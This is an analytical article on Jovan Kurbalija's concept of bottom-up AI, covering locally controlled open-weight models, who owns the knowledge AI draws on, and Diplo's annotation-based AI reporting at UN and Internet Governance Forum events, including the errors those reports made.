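# Jovan Kurbalija on bottom-up AI and the protection of knowledge

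## What does Kurbalija mean by bottom-up AI?

Bottom-up AI is Jovan Kurbalija's name for artificial intelligence that people, institutions or communities build from openly available models and their own knowledge, and control themselves. He contrasts it with top-down AI, meaning large general systems such as ChatGPT that one company builds and runs for everybody. Kurbalija, a former diplomat, directs Diplo, a Geneva organisation that trains diplomats and studies digital policy, and heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for digital policy discussions. Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, a biography on Diplo's own policy site, dates his work on technology and diplomacy to 1992, when he set up a unit on the subject at a diplomatic academy in Malta. He later sat on the UN working group on internet governance and advised the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting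 on internet policy.

In November 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Kurbalija presented a project meant to tie AI development more closely to society's needs, according to Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019). He now treats bottom-up AI as the practical side of that project.

### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that answers questions, summarises and translates by predicting text. A company makes one by running an enormous quantity of writing, the training data, through the program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions improve. A copy of the weights is effectively a copy of the model. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on machines it controls, which users reach over the internet.

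Developers of open-weight models publish their models' numerical weights. According to Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, other developers can then download the weights, run the model on local servers and retrain it on other data. Kurbalija usually calls this "open source", though strictly that term also requires open code and information about the training.

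A local model runs on the user's or institution's own hardware, so questions and documents can stay there. Smaller models make this easier because they need less memory and computing power. Development Gateway (2026) points out that some can run on a laptop with no internet connection, and that these are less capable than large systems but still useful.

A downloaded model has not been trained on a ministry's files or a cooperative's records. The owner can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the owner's texts so that its weights change. Alternatively, a search program can find relevant passages in the owner's archive and supply them to the model with each question. The second method is usually cheaper and lets the owner withdraw a document later, which matters to owners who want control.

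### The argument of 2023

Kurbalija's main early statement of the idea is *The case for bottom-up AI*, which Al Jazeera published in June 2023. He argues that each question to a chatbot reveals something about how the user thinks, and that a company that collects millions of questions can extract patterns from them and sell the result. He fears that corporate or government monopolies will come to control people's access to their own knowledge, a condition he calls "knowledge slavery".

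Open models offer a way to avoid this. Kurbalija rejects the view that powerful AI requires big data, and he cites a leaked Google memo and the open models Llama, Alpaca and Vicuna as signs that the gap with ChatGPT was closing at low cost. He reasons that if good algorithms are free, good data becomes scarce. At the time, companies were paying workers in countries such as Kenya and India to label data, for instance by marking whether a piece of text was useful. He objects to this on grounds of labour law and data protection, and because such labelling cannot provide in-depth expertise. Only somebody who negotiates treaties can judge which paragraph of a draft treaty will cause trouble. So he wants experts to label data as part of their ordinary work, as Diplo's staff do when they annotate texts for teaching and research.

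In Kurbalija's bottom-up AI, the people who supply the knowledge keep control and decide when to share the resulting patterns with a community, a country or humanity at large. At the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, he said that Diplo likes to share its work openly. He was troubled by having to contribute it to OpenAI or Google because they provide the technology.

Kurbalija's argument weakens when he turns to governance. If people own their AI, he writes, privacy and intellectual property come under their control, and even fears for humanity's survival become less prominent. But a community that owns a small model does not stop a company from training a much larger one, which is the kind of model those fears are about. The claim would hold only if most users left the big platforms, which Kurbalija does not predict. He grants that some people will stay with top-down AI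 out of inertia and that the two kinds may coexist. In that case, bottom-up AI protects the people who build it, but the concentration of power he objects to remains.

In practice, "building" bottom-up AI means adding knowledge to a large developer's model, adjusting it and deciding how to use it. Kurbalija told the Kyoto audience that training a big model takes a great deal of hardware, and that nobody does it in a garage. He credited Llama to Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had its own competitive reasons for releasing it. University researchers had made Alpaca and Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama. The developer of such a model may stop publishing new versions whenever it likes, though it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

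In the Al Jazeera article, Kurbalija called bottom-up AI technically possible and ethically desirable. By January 2026 he had added affordability, and in the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) he calls it "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable". Feasible means that open models exist and that an institution can run them on its own machines. The affordability comes from adapting a model that somebody else has already paid to train, since training is the most expensive step. He had explained the ethical part in Kyoto, where he said that such AI lets people preserve their knowledge, which in his view defines them as individuals, families and cultures.

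The first two parts are matters of fact, and whether they hold can vary by task. A model that summarises minutes well on an office server may do legal analysis badly. The ethical part rests on the premise that people lose something of their own when they use a central system instead.

### Kenya, ubuntu and small states

In Mwanaspoti's *Kenya can use open-source solutions for ‘bottom-up AI’*, Kurbalija applies the idea to Kenya. He asks whether the country can make AI in the manner of "Jua Kali". The phrase is Swahili for "hot sun", and Kenyans use it for the informal trades whose workers make and mend things, often outdoors, with whatever materials they have. He answers yes, because open models and small sets of good data remove the need for vast investment. He mentions Falcon, an Emirati model from 2023, and Bard, a name that Google dropped in February 2024, which dates the article to within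 months of the Al Jazeera piece.

Kurbalija cites the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi and the mobile payment service M-Pesa as evidence of Kenyan inventiveness. Ushahidi fits his case well, but M-Pesa fits it less well because Safaricom, the country's dominant telephone company, launched it.

Farmers are his main example. They would record spoken accounts of what they know about crops and markets, and others would annotate the recordings much as Diplo's staff annotate texts. Voice and video matter because much farming knowledge has never been written down. Farmers, traders and teachers could then use AI systems that hold and protect skills passed down over generations. Kurbalija names no pilot project or budget. He also does not say who would keep the recordings, or who may speak for a whole district about the knowledge its people share.

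He writes that the main obstacle is organisational and lies in the priorities of society and policy. He had made a similar point in Al Jazeera, blaming habits of mind that favour controlling information over sharing it. This is in some tension with the rest of his case, because bottom-up AI is supposed to help people keep their knowledge, but colleagues or neighbours must first share far more of it with one another than they are used to. An organisation whose departments don't share their files will get little from its own model, however good the software.

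Later evidence from Kenya suggests that funding is a second obstacle. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy for 2025–2030 aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown solutions, but that most funding for AI research there still comes from foreign grants and multinational corporations. In July 2026, Njaaga described a proposal from Kenyan researchers that is close to Kurbalija's. They called for African governments to build homegrown systems on Chinese open models. As in Kurbalija's approach, ownership would cover only what is built on top of those models.

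The World Bank's *Small AI, big impact* describes a related idea, "Small AI", which refers to affordable, accessible and context-specific systems that run on phones or laptops with small datasets. A company could build such a system and still control both the system and what its users put into it, which for Kurbalija would defeat the purpose of bottom-up AI.

In Kyoto, Kurbalija said that the first building block of bottom-up AI is to codify local traditions and practices. His example was ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. People will ask AI systems about family, knowledge and happiness, and he does not think European philosophy alone should shape the answers. Much of ubuntu exists in practices and has no canonical text, so someone has to write it down or record it before a model can use it.

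A young Brazilian in the audience asked whether anyone was using AI to preserve the history and culture of small communities. Kurbalija replied that it could and should happen and that open tools made it technically easy, but that he knew of no such initiative and saw no interest in supporting one. He suggested that Brazil press UNESCO to act.

The proposal was more concrete for small states. Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, told the same session that a foreign ministry could build its own system from the policy papers it had written over the years. Its diplomats would use the output as a starting point for a negotiating position and would still have to do the thinking. Kurbalija added the case of a country with three diplomats in Geneva, who cannot follow every meeting on health, migration and human rights. A system with information about the country's interests could alert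 them when a discussion elsewhere touched on a relevant topic, such as maritime security. He has since applied the approach to humanitarian work. Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response* reports his argument that AI for the Red Cross and Red Crescent should be built on the practical knowledge of their millions of volunteers and staff.

### The question of connection

Kurbalija's emphasis had shifted by his annual forecast for 2026, which Diplo broadcast on 8 January that year. He said that AI was becoming a commodity and estimated that there were already thousands of large language models. Having one's own AI would therefore soon be unremarkable. He expected small models to run on institutional servers during the year and was ready to bet that they would run on phones as well. He said the important difference would be whether the AI on a person's phone connects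 to a central system, such as OpenAI's or DeepSeek's, or stays local and wholly under its owner's control. He compared the connected kind to a Fitbit, which sends its wearer's information to somebody else.

This is a stricter test than the one he set in 2023. Suppose a foreign ministry builds an assistant for its policy papers on a company's model, which it reaches through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The staff choose and label the documents, much as the Al Jazeera article recommends. But the assistant still sends the company each question and the passages needed to answer it, so it fails the test. An open-weight model on a rented cloud server is harder to classify, because the ministry can move the model elsewhere but another firm owns the machine. A model on the ministry's own server with no outside link passes. Kurbalija presents a choice between two conditions,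 but many institutions will fall somewhere between them.

As a second-best option, Kurbalija proposes that people who cannot make their own AI should at least be able to move their work from one platform to another. He wants common technical standards for this, so that AI users do not get stuck the way social media users did.

To explain why small models should be enough, Kurbalija described analysing his own writing over his Christmas holiday. He found a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about thirty ways of framing an issue. He asked why he would need a giant platform when a small AI could extend his thinking. The exercise shows that a small model might imitate his style, but it is weak evidence of how large a model he needs, since people often turn to these systems for things they do not already know.

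His advice to governments follows from the same view. If he were prime minister of "Ruritania", a stock name for an imaginary small country, he would put more money into schools, preserving local knowledge and domestic open-source platforms, and building a large language model would not be the priority. He has heard delegates at UN events lament that their countries lack one, and his answer is "who cares?" He suggested that a slow start could even be a blessing if it lets a country avoid the rush into hardware and spend on skills and knowledge first.

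Much of this advice is sound even if one rejects bottom-up AI, because schools and well-kept archives remain valuable when the models change. The advice assumes that developers abroad will keep publishing models worth adapting, and that some of those models work in the languages Ruritanians speak. If none of the thousands of models handles a country's language well, its government might have to pay to develop some.

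## Who should own the knowledge that AI is built from?

Kurbalija's advice to Ruritania rests on a claim that governments are guarding the wrong thing when they talk about protecting data. In the January 2026 forecast that Digital Watch transcribed, he calls data "just ingredients" and says the critical battle is over knowledge, by which he means the insights, reflections and possible wisdom that people produce when they talk, study and work. In a negotiation, for example, the attendance list is data, while knowledge includes a delegate's account of why another country gave way on one paragraph and what it will probably want in return.

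Kurbalija thinks the UN once understood this. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), he told the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 that "knowledge" was the key term in the documents of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. He said that recent texts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact refer only to data.

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. A ministry's negotiating strategy may contain very little such information, so a company could obey every privacy rule and still learn the strategy.

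### What a meeting summariser passes on

Kurbalija used the webinar he was speaking in as an example. He said that if somebody had switched on an AI summariser, it was capturing the participants' knowledge as they talked.

In such a tool, the meeting service usually carries the sound, and a speech recogniser turns it into a transcript with names and times. The service sends the transcript to a language model, which may belong to another company, with an instruction to pick out the main points. The model returns a page setting out who wanted what, why, and what they agreed. Participants may then correct the page or ask follow-up questions, and their corrections show what an experienced person considers important. By the end, the provider has received an hour of talk, a summary and some expert annotation. Kurbalija wants Diplo's staff to produce the same kind of annotation for Diplo.

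Any company that receives readable text can technically keep a copy, and the customer can't see whether it has. The contract determines how long the company can store the text, whether its staff can read it, and whether it can train later models on it. Terms differ between products, and sometimes between free and business accounts for the same product. Providers can also revise them. Training matters most because it is much harder to remove what a model has learned from a transcript than to delete the transcript itself.

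Kurbalija tends to conflate these questions. In Digital Watch's *WS #78 Intelligent machines and society* (2024), the transcript of another session at the forum, he says that people who interact with ChatGPT are training the model. Whether their conversations are used for training depends on the account and its settings.

Kurbalija offered some evidence of his own in June 2025, when he said that Diplo had put very specific, contextual knowledge into big AI systems and found that they took it and repackaged it. He gave no further details. If the material came back in the same conversation or account, that wouldn't show that a provider had trained on it, because chatbots can reuse earlier text. To show training, Diplo would have to recover the material from an unconnected account and rule out the public web, where Diplo publishes much of its work, as the source.

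His colleague Sorina Teleanu gave a better-documented reason for worrying about companies' terms. She told the 2024 session that Diplo had read the privacy policies of eight or nine companies showing neurotechnology (devices that process brain signals) at a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva. Under one policy, anyone who used the service agreed to the processing of their brain data. The others dealt mainly with website cookies.

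### From capture to "techno-slavery"

Kurbalija's warning of "knowledge slavery" rests on the claim that people should own the patterns AI derives from their thinking. In IGF's *WS #186 Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), the written proposal for the Kyoto session, he and his colleagues argue for this on the grounds that people have always owned their thinking patterns.

For monopolies to control people's access to their own knowledge, companies would first have to codify how people think, and a few companies would have to end up holding most of the result. People would then have to become so used to getting knowledge through those companies' systems that they lost other ways of getting it. At that point, the systems' owners would in effect be choosing for them.

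By January 2026 he was using a stronger term, "techno-slavery". He named it as the risk when the webinar's moderator asked him about techno-feudalism, the idea that the owners of digital platforms have become something like feudal lords. Peasants under feudalism had some agency, he said, whereas slavery means having no right to choose and no respect for one's dignity. He said he did not want to be alarmist, but he thought techno-feudalism was likely and techno-slavery a further danger if people passed all their knowledge to big systems.

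The comparison with slavery doesn't hold for most users, because they can stop using a chatbot they dislike or try another, while a slave cannot leave. Kurbalija himself also counts thousands of language models, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly over anybody's knowledge. He would probably answer that the market will not stay that way. In the same webinar, he predicted many small bursts in the AI bubble, with a few big companies absorbing start-ups and the industry becoming more centralised.

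Kurbalija has a better case when someone else makes the choice. An employee may have no say over the summariser an employer has bought, and the other people in the meeting have even less. He also described a person in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube and lost the channel. YouTube ignored the complaint and the government could not help. That person was free to leave, but leaving meant losing the business. This is serious dependence, and feudalism describes it rather well, though Kurbalija finds that comparison too mild.

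Knowledge also differs from land or labour in that a person who gives it away still has it. A diplomat whose reasoning ends up in a company's model can reason as well as before, but may lose the advantage of being one of the few who can. Timcke describes this in *The Enclosure of the Mind* without the language of slavery. He argues from a Marxian standpoint that AI allows knowledge to be detached from the people who hold it and reorganised as infrastructure that others own and charge rent for. The harm he describes is economic, and it can happen to people who remain free to leave.

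Kurbalija also complains that students who have ChatGPT write their essays no longer develop critical thinking. A model on the student's own laptop would do the same damage. He partly concedes this at the end of the webinar, when he says that if the AI is wholly his, then automating his life or even giving up his free will is his own decision. So he is defending the right to decide, which a person could use badly.

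### Rule by AI or by its owners

One member of the webinar's audience asked whether AI would take over, and another asked whether a private elite would use AI to override everyone else's wishes. Kurbalija said the main issue was whether the people who own and develop AI would rule. He was sceptical about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and said he did not know whether there would be an extinction risk. He wanted to deal first with what was already happening in schools and jobs, while keeping extinction "on the radar".

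Kurbalija's suspicion goes back to the 2023 Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, where, according to the captions, he found it odd that company leaders toured parliaments warning about technology they were still investing in. He divided AI regulation into rules for hardware, data, algorithms and applications. He said leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred to talk about future "capabilities", the vaguest target for regulation, and avoided data, which raised copyright problems. He suspected that they wanted rules that would stop others from catching up.

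Other critics made similar arguments. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the machine-learning education group fast.ai replied to a public statement on extinction risk that AI leaders had signed. The group argued that the regulations these leaders proposed would further cement their power, and doubted that the threat was as pressing as nuclear war or climate change.

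In December 2024, Kurbalija went further and called longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, an ideology. He likened it to the communism he grew up under, when people were told to ask no questions because an ideal society would arrive in thirty or forty years. He admitted that he was caricaturing. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because communist parties asked people to put up with present hardship for a future good, while many of those who warn of extinction want AI companies to slow down now, which would cost the companies money.

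A warning may serve a company's interests and still be correct, and many people who give it have no company to protect. A researcher from Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, reverses Kurbalija's priorities in an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026). Asked how societies could build resilience to AI, the researcher replied that the question assumed humans would continue to exist, and that preventing extinction should come before every other effort. Kurbalija's order is easier to defend if AI has stopped improving. He said in January 2026 that large language models had reached a plateau, but progress during 2026 has contradicted him.

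The two dangers are also harder to separate than he suggests. AI's owners can rule through it only if they can control it. Kurbalija largely takes this control for granted, because he thinks of AI as a tool and applies a simple rule of liability to it. He told the 2024 session that, as Diplo's director, he is responsible if its chatbot insults or harms somebody, since nobody forced him to offer it. He traces the principle to Hammurabi, the Babylonian king whose laws punished a builder if a house he had built collapsed. The rule is sensible for a chatbot, but it can only assign blame after the harm has happened.

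### The right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija also wants a new human right. The Kyoto proposal describes optimisation as a goal for machines, says people cannot beat them at it, and calls for a "right to be humanly imperfect". In December 2024, he said this should include the right to be lazy, to make mistakes, to remain natural without being "hacked biologically", to disconnect, to be anonymous, and to be hired in preference to machines. He said the human rights community in Geneva looked at him as though he came from another planet.

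Kurbalija argues that idle people make breakthroughs. His examples are the Greek philosophers, who had time to walk in parks, and the leisured British, who invented football and tennis. He acknowledges that other people were working for the British elite. Many of the workers in Athens were slaves, so the Greek example shows at least as clearly that some people's leisure depends on other people's work.

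The items on his list are at very different stages. French employees have had a right to disconnect from work messages since 2017. A right to be employed ahead of a machine would be far more radical, because some employer would have to pay for it, and he does not say which employer. Others are also drawn to the general idea. Big Medium highlights an essay on "the right to resist optimization" by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The essay comes from a collection compiled by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI.

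By January 2026 Kurbalija was accusing the human rights community of inertia. He said it kept repeating speeches about bias and ethics while completely ignoring the rights that make people human, which concern cognition, knowledge, education and dignity. "Completely" is too strong, because Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and the Universal Declaration of 1948 already covers freedom of thought and the rights to work and education. But there may be no account yet of what those older rights require when a student gets a book's contents through a company's AI model.

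Bias was still under debate at the June 2025 session, where Kurbalija said that humans are biased too and that only illegal or harmful biases need removing. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, agreed that everyone is biased. But she pointed out that in many settings human decision-makers have to give reasons, which others can challenge, and that comparable reasons have been hard to get from AI systems.

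### Local storage, portability and governments

Kurbalija's first protection is to keep the knowledge on one's own machines, so that a provider never receives it and therefore cannot keep it. This follows from how the summariser works.

His fallback is the common standards that would let people change platforms. Without them, he says, model weights, data and knowledge graphs (maps of how ideas or arguments relate) could tie a user to one platform. Documents and annotations transfer well if both companies accept a common format. Weights that a customer has adjusted on one company's model are generally useless in a different model, and a company with a closed model may never hand them over. Kurbalija conceded that the systems people build in Diplo's courses work together only within Diplo, because it cannot impose standards on the big companies.

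Portability solves a different problem from the one Kurbalija started with. A ministry that moves to a new provider is no longer locked in to the old one, but the old provider may still hold whatever its contract let it keep, and the new one now receives the ministry's questions too.

His third protection is a government that can defend its citizens' digital interests. He says that under the social contract, people pay taxes and do military service in return for the state's protection, and that states are failing to provide that protection online. In his view, only Washington and Beijing could have helped someone in the Serbian YouTuber's position. He supports the right of Germany or the European Union to regulate content on their own territory, but he expected little progress on protection in 2026.

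This is in some tension with his 2023 warning about government as well as corporate monopolies. A state strong enough to take on YouTube could also demand the village recordings or the private archive that bottom-up AI is supposed to protect. Local storage helps against both companies and governments, which may be why he puts it first.

### Can anyone own a way of thinking?

The claim that people own their thinking patterns has little support in copyright law. Copyright protects expression, such as the wording of a report or the recording of a speech, but leaves ideas, facts and methods free for others to use. If a model learns from thousands of documents that small island states often trade concessions on fishing for support on shipping, no diplomat owns that pattern, even if every document is under copyright.

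Confidentiality law comes closer to what Kurbalija wants, because it can protect an idea for as long as the holder keeps it secret. It does not protect anything already published. His preference for local storage is therefore good legal advice for unpublished knowledge, as well as a political position.

Court cases on AI training have mostly concerned the copying of published works. In *AI and the Corporate Capture of Knowledge*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and J. B. Branch contrast these cases with that of Aaron Swartz. Swartz downloaded thousands of academic articles to make them public, faced decades in prison, and died by suicide in 2013. Schneier and Branch argue that AI companies copy far more for profit and pay settlements as a cost of doing business. Their example is Anthropic's 2025 settlement, reportedly $1.5 billion, or about $3,000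 a book for some 500,000 works. They say scholars put the liability the company avoided at over $1 trillion.

Their account leaves out a distinction that matters for ownership, between training on books and keeping pirated copies of them. In June 2025, before the settlement, a federal judge in California ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without permission. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library from pirated copies, and the settlement dealt with that. In the same week, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts. Even if authors won every such case, they would gain control only over copies of their texts, and others could still use a farmer's method or a negotiator's judgement as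 freely as before.

Schneier and Branch are closer to Kurbalija when they discuss power, a concern that doesn't depend on anyone owning an idea. They write that people increasingly learn about law, medicine and public policy through AI, so whoever controls the training data and the machines influences which questions people can ask and whose expertise counts.

Shared knowledge is even harder to assign to an owner. Ubuntu belongs to people in many countries, and nobody can sign a licence for all of them. A smaller group can control its knowledge better if it has an organisation it trusts. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that wanted a model for te reo, the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days. It trained the model on its own hardware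 and wrote a licence meant to stop anyone from using the data against the community. Te Hiku acts as guardian of a defined set of recordings, which is much more workable than owning a language.

Kurbalija himself sometimes makes a more modest demand. In June 2025 he said that a local community's knowledge "belongs to somebody or should be attributed", and could then be shared. Attribution is feasible when a system looks up a document, because it can cite it, but much harder when an answer draws on patterns that a model absorbed from millions of texts in training. Kurbalija claims that the big companies could name their sources if they wished, which is persuasive only for answers based on documents the system has looked up.

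### Choosing what to share

Kurbalija favours Creative Commons, a family of licences that let others reuse a work on stated terms, yet he objects when big companies end up with Diplo's knowledge. He answers this apparent inconsistency by saying that sharing is a right, so whoever holds the knowledge should choose whether to share it and with whom. For example, he and Teleanu might annotate a text and keep the notes to themselves, pass them to Diplo, or publish them.

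That answers the objection for unpublished material. If a company obtains Diplo's notes only because Diplo needed its software, Diplo has not given them away. The reply is weaker for a report that Diplo has already put online under an open licence, because Diplo has then chosen to share it with everyone, including companies. Lisa Janicke Hinchliffe wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen in November 2025 that Creative Commons licences expand the permitted uses of a work and do not restrict them. An open licence therefore cannot stop a company from training on a text if the law already allows it.

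Diplo could publish less, or on stricter terms. Molly White, a technology writer and Wikipedia editor, argues against such restrictions in *Wait, not like that*. She understands why people who gave their work away feel cheated when trillion-dollar companies use it. But companies have also trained on fully copyrighted works, so she sees no sign that stricter licences stop them. Paywalls and tests to block bots, she says, mostly keep out people with little money, people with disabilities, and search engines. She asks whether it matters that a child who learns from ChatGPT how carbon dioxide traps heat is getting an explanation that began on Wikipedia.

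She fears that AI companies will exhaust the projects they draw on. Their automated traffic adds to Wikipedia's expenses and takes up its engineers' time, and AI answers without links bring it no new editors or donors. She wants companies to pay for heavy use, as Wikipedia's parent foundation already invites them to do, and to credit their sources. She also suggests that contributors bargain collectively, as unions do.

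Despite their different slogans, White and Kurbalija both want attribution, and both fear that a few companies will decide who gets access to knowledge. They are mostly thinking of different material, since her examples are things people published on purpose and his strongest ones are meetings, draft positions and private notes. White's advice carries a risk that Kostakis and Tympas illustrate with the history of Linux. Volunteers built that free operating system hoping to give everyone a fairer chance, but the biggest technology companies came to rely on it.

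Openness may also help the wrong people because some are better able to use open knowledge than others. *The politics of open knowledge*, the abstract of an article based on a September 2025 keynote, focuses on who can use, produce and evaluate knowledge rather than who owns it. That ability depends on money, education and connections. A company with a data centre can do more with an open archive than a three-person diplomatic mission can. This fits Kurbalija's advice to spend on schools and skills better than it fits what he says about ownership.

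Bottom-up AI also depends on other people sharing what they write. The models that Kurbalija wants communities to adapt learned much of what they can do from text that strangers put online. If every ministry and village kept its archive to itself, developers of open models would have less high-quality text to train on, and the shortage would be worst in the languages those models already handle badly.

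## What has Diplo built, and what does it show?

In Kyoto in 2023, Kurbalija said that explaining bottom-up AI was different from proving that it worked in practice. Diplo has tried to provide that proof by using AI in its own teaching, research and reporting. The oldest idea in its tools, which it calls DiploAI, is a way of reading that Diplo has taught for about twenty years.

### Annotation as labelled data

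Kurbalija likes to highlight texts and write in the margin, and he designed Diplo's teaching method around the habit. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, he demonstrated the method in Kyoto with a text about the Middle East. A reader highlights a passage and attaches a question for a colleague, such as what she thinks of the argument, and the colleague answers beside the passage. The software keeps the exchange with the text, so an AI system that later processes the text also has a record of which passages two specialists discussed and what they said. The exchanges link people, passages and topics in a knowledge graph.

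An invented example shows what comments attached to a text can add. Ana is reading a draft UN statement under which states "shall endeavour" to speed up repairs to undersea cables. She highlights the two words and asks Marko whether last year's draft was stronger. Marko replies that it had "shall ensure", and that two coastal states objected because they wanted to keep control over permits for repair ships. A year later, a colleague asks the AI assistant why the wording changed. A search program finds the paragraph with Marko's reply attached, and the language model writes an answer from both. With the draft alone, the model could only have guessed the reason. But if Marko remembered wrongly, the answer repeats his mistake and cites his reply as the source.

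Kurbalija contrasts this with the paid labelling he had criticised in Al Jazeera. In Kyoto he mentioned a strike in Kenya by people who worked on OpenAI's data. He was probably thinking of the dispute at Sama, a contractor that had paid Kenyan employees two dollars an hour or less to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. In July 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. Their labels helped OpenAI build a filter for abusive text. The work of Diplo's annotators could not replace that labelling, and Diplo benefits from the labelling whenever it uses an OpenAI model.

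According to the captions from IGF (2024), Kurbalija repeated at the 2024 forum in Riyadh that such workers lack the expertise to label a text like the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. But AI companies also hire lawyers, doctors and scientists to write and grade training examples, so Diplo's real advantage is that its labels are a by-product of ordinary work.

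Kurbalija said that Diplo had collected half a million annotations in almost 25 years, and that a big company would need three to five years to catch up. The total is a poor measure of quality, since a note reading "good point" presumably counts as much as Marko's explanation.

Kurbalija said the biggest hurdle was linking human and artificial intelligence, because people are not used to reading for one another. He thought ten or twenty people who annotated for each other could outdo big systems built by thousands, but organisations might need ten or fifteen years to learn to work this way. Diplo still had some trouble with it after two decades of annotation, and a foreign ministry would start with much less experience.

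### Reporting from the UN and the forum

Diplo has reported from the Internet Governance Forum since the first one in 2006, at first with people taking notes by hand. In 2023 it tried using AI to report on one of its own online debates. Höne wrote the human summary, while Diplo's AI team generated part of a second summary during the event (Höne, 2023, *Will AI take over diplomatic reporting*).

Two of the speakers suggested how diplomats and AI might divide the work. Umej Bhatia, who headed Singapore's mission in Geneva, thought AI could summarise national statements, which mostly repeat known positions, if diplomats checked for mistranslations and double meanings. Liz Galvez, a former British diplomat, would also let AI produce much of the factual record, but would leave the analysis to diplomats because it depends on political judgement, trusted contacts and off-the-record conversations.

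That autumn Diplo processed the leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly. It published a transcript, a summary and a knowledge graph for each country, and compiled a report on what each government had said about digital issues. Users could also ask questions about the whole collection, such as how to combine action on climate change with action on gender. For a Security Council session, the system showed which passages from the speeches each answer was based on.

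Those parts are the passages a search program gave the language model. They show what material the model received, but not that its answer follows from that material. Kurbalija called naming the source a first step, because nobody can fully explain how a neural network gets from the passage to the answer.

By the 2024 forum, AI did most of the writing. Andrijana Gavrilović, who used to take notes for Diplo, explained the process. Diplo records each session and uses AI to transcribe it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes and produces up to 30 pages. Staff mark where each speaker begins and ends. A language model then writes a report of about 1,000 words, lists each speaker's arguments, and picks out agreements, disagreements and possible follow-up questions. Diplo also makes a knowledge graph connecting speakers and topics for each session, and another for the whole day, so participants can see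 who raised the same subject in another room.

Gavrilović said the system could produce 50 reports a day. A person needed at least nine hours to attend three sessions and write them up, and was no longer coherent by the third report.

Diplomats at the UN searched the leaders' speeches for countries that had made similar points, then approached those countries' delegates about a joint initiative. Diplo had not expected this use. Kurbalija said he knew of two such cases, though he did not name the countries or say what came of the talks. This is the best evidence in Diplo's accounts that the reports affect what people do.

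According to Diplo (2025), participants at the 2025 forum could choose topics and receive updates on them. Diplo provided the coverage in partnership with the forum's secretariat and the Norwegian government. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge*, a running list of the events Diplo covers, shows 50 session reports from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and four from the UN's review of the World Summit on the Information Society a month earlier.

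### What the checks miss

How much people check the AI's work depends on the product. For almost any session of the 2023 forum, Diplo offered both a summary by experts and a report drafted by AI. In *IGF's knowledge unlocked* (2023), a Diplo transcript of another event at the forum, Kurbalija admits that the quality sometimes left staff "underwhelmed", but says the system learns from their corrections. In 2024, people still cleaned the transcripts and chose the highlights for the daily summary. Diplo says experts verified the personalised updates of 2025.

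Diplo does not make that promise for every session report. On Digital Watch, it presents the AI material from a February 2025 meeting on submarine cables as the AI produced it, "including potential errors", and gives an address for corrections. This leaves readers to notice any mistakes.

Errors in the AI report can be difficult to spot because the prose is fluent. At the 2023 event, Markus Kummer, who ran the forum's secretariat in its early years, recalled a prediction that industry would bring the next billions of people online almost automatically and that the last billion would be the challenge. The AI report says instead that people had expected industry to connect the last billion. Teleanu said that after two days of working with the reporting system, she didn't expect AI to take her job anytime soon. The report presents this as a consensus among the speakers that AI does not harm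 jobs.

Other errors concern who said what. Diplo's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), the AI report of the Kyoto session, credits the audience with the argument that AI could give a tiny civil society group the influence of a large one. Kurbalija had made that argument, in reply to a Brazilian campaigner. The AI summary of his January 2026 webinar credits the moderator with Kurbalija's complaint about students who use ChatGPT for their essays. Such errors matter in diplomacy, where a position means little if it is attributed to the wrong country. A handful of examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that mistakes got past the checks.

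An audience member in Riyadh asked Kurbalija how Diplo dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. He replied that it was very minimal and that he had not noticed any, and asked people to tell Diplo if they did. He credited a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is, along with retrieving source passages and using knowledge graphs, which he thought made hallucination almost impossible. Retrieval helps a model stay close to its sources, but in the examples above the system had the right transcript and still summarised it wrongly, and a graph made from that transcript can contain the same wrong link.

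The same questioner asked about silence, which diplomats sometimes use to send a message. Kurbalija conceded that AI works from what people put into it, which does not include silence. Diplo works around this by presuming that people who do not complain agree, a presumption he called tricky.

### The summer school

In August 2023, Diplo gave AI advisers to students negotiating their own version of the Global Digital Compact at a summer school in Driebergen, in the Netherlands. Teleanu, who ran the exercise, told the Kyoto audience that there were about 25 students in five teams, but Diplo's written record, *Global Digital Compact* (2024), reports 22 students and eight delegations, including Brazil, China, the African Union and the private sector. The written figures are probably right, since the record names every delegation and the College of Europe, a partner in the school, says each working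 group had about 20 people.

Diplo's staff in Belgrade built an adviser for each student team from documents on digital policy and submissions to the UN process by governments and others. According to Teleanu, the students used the advisers to improve their wording and learn new things about their own country or group, but concluded that they had to assess the answers critically rather than simply rely on them. She considered that discussion the most beautiful part of the exercise. In her view, schools that ban such tools deny students the chance to learn this.

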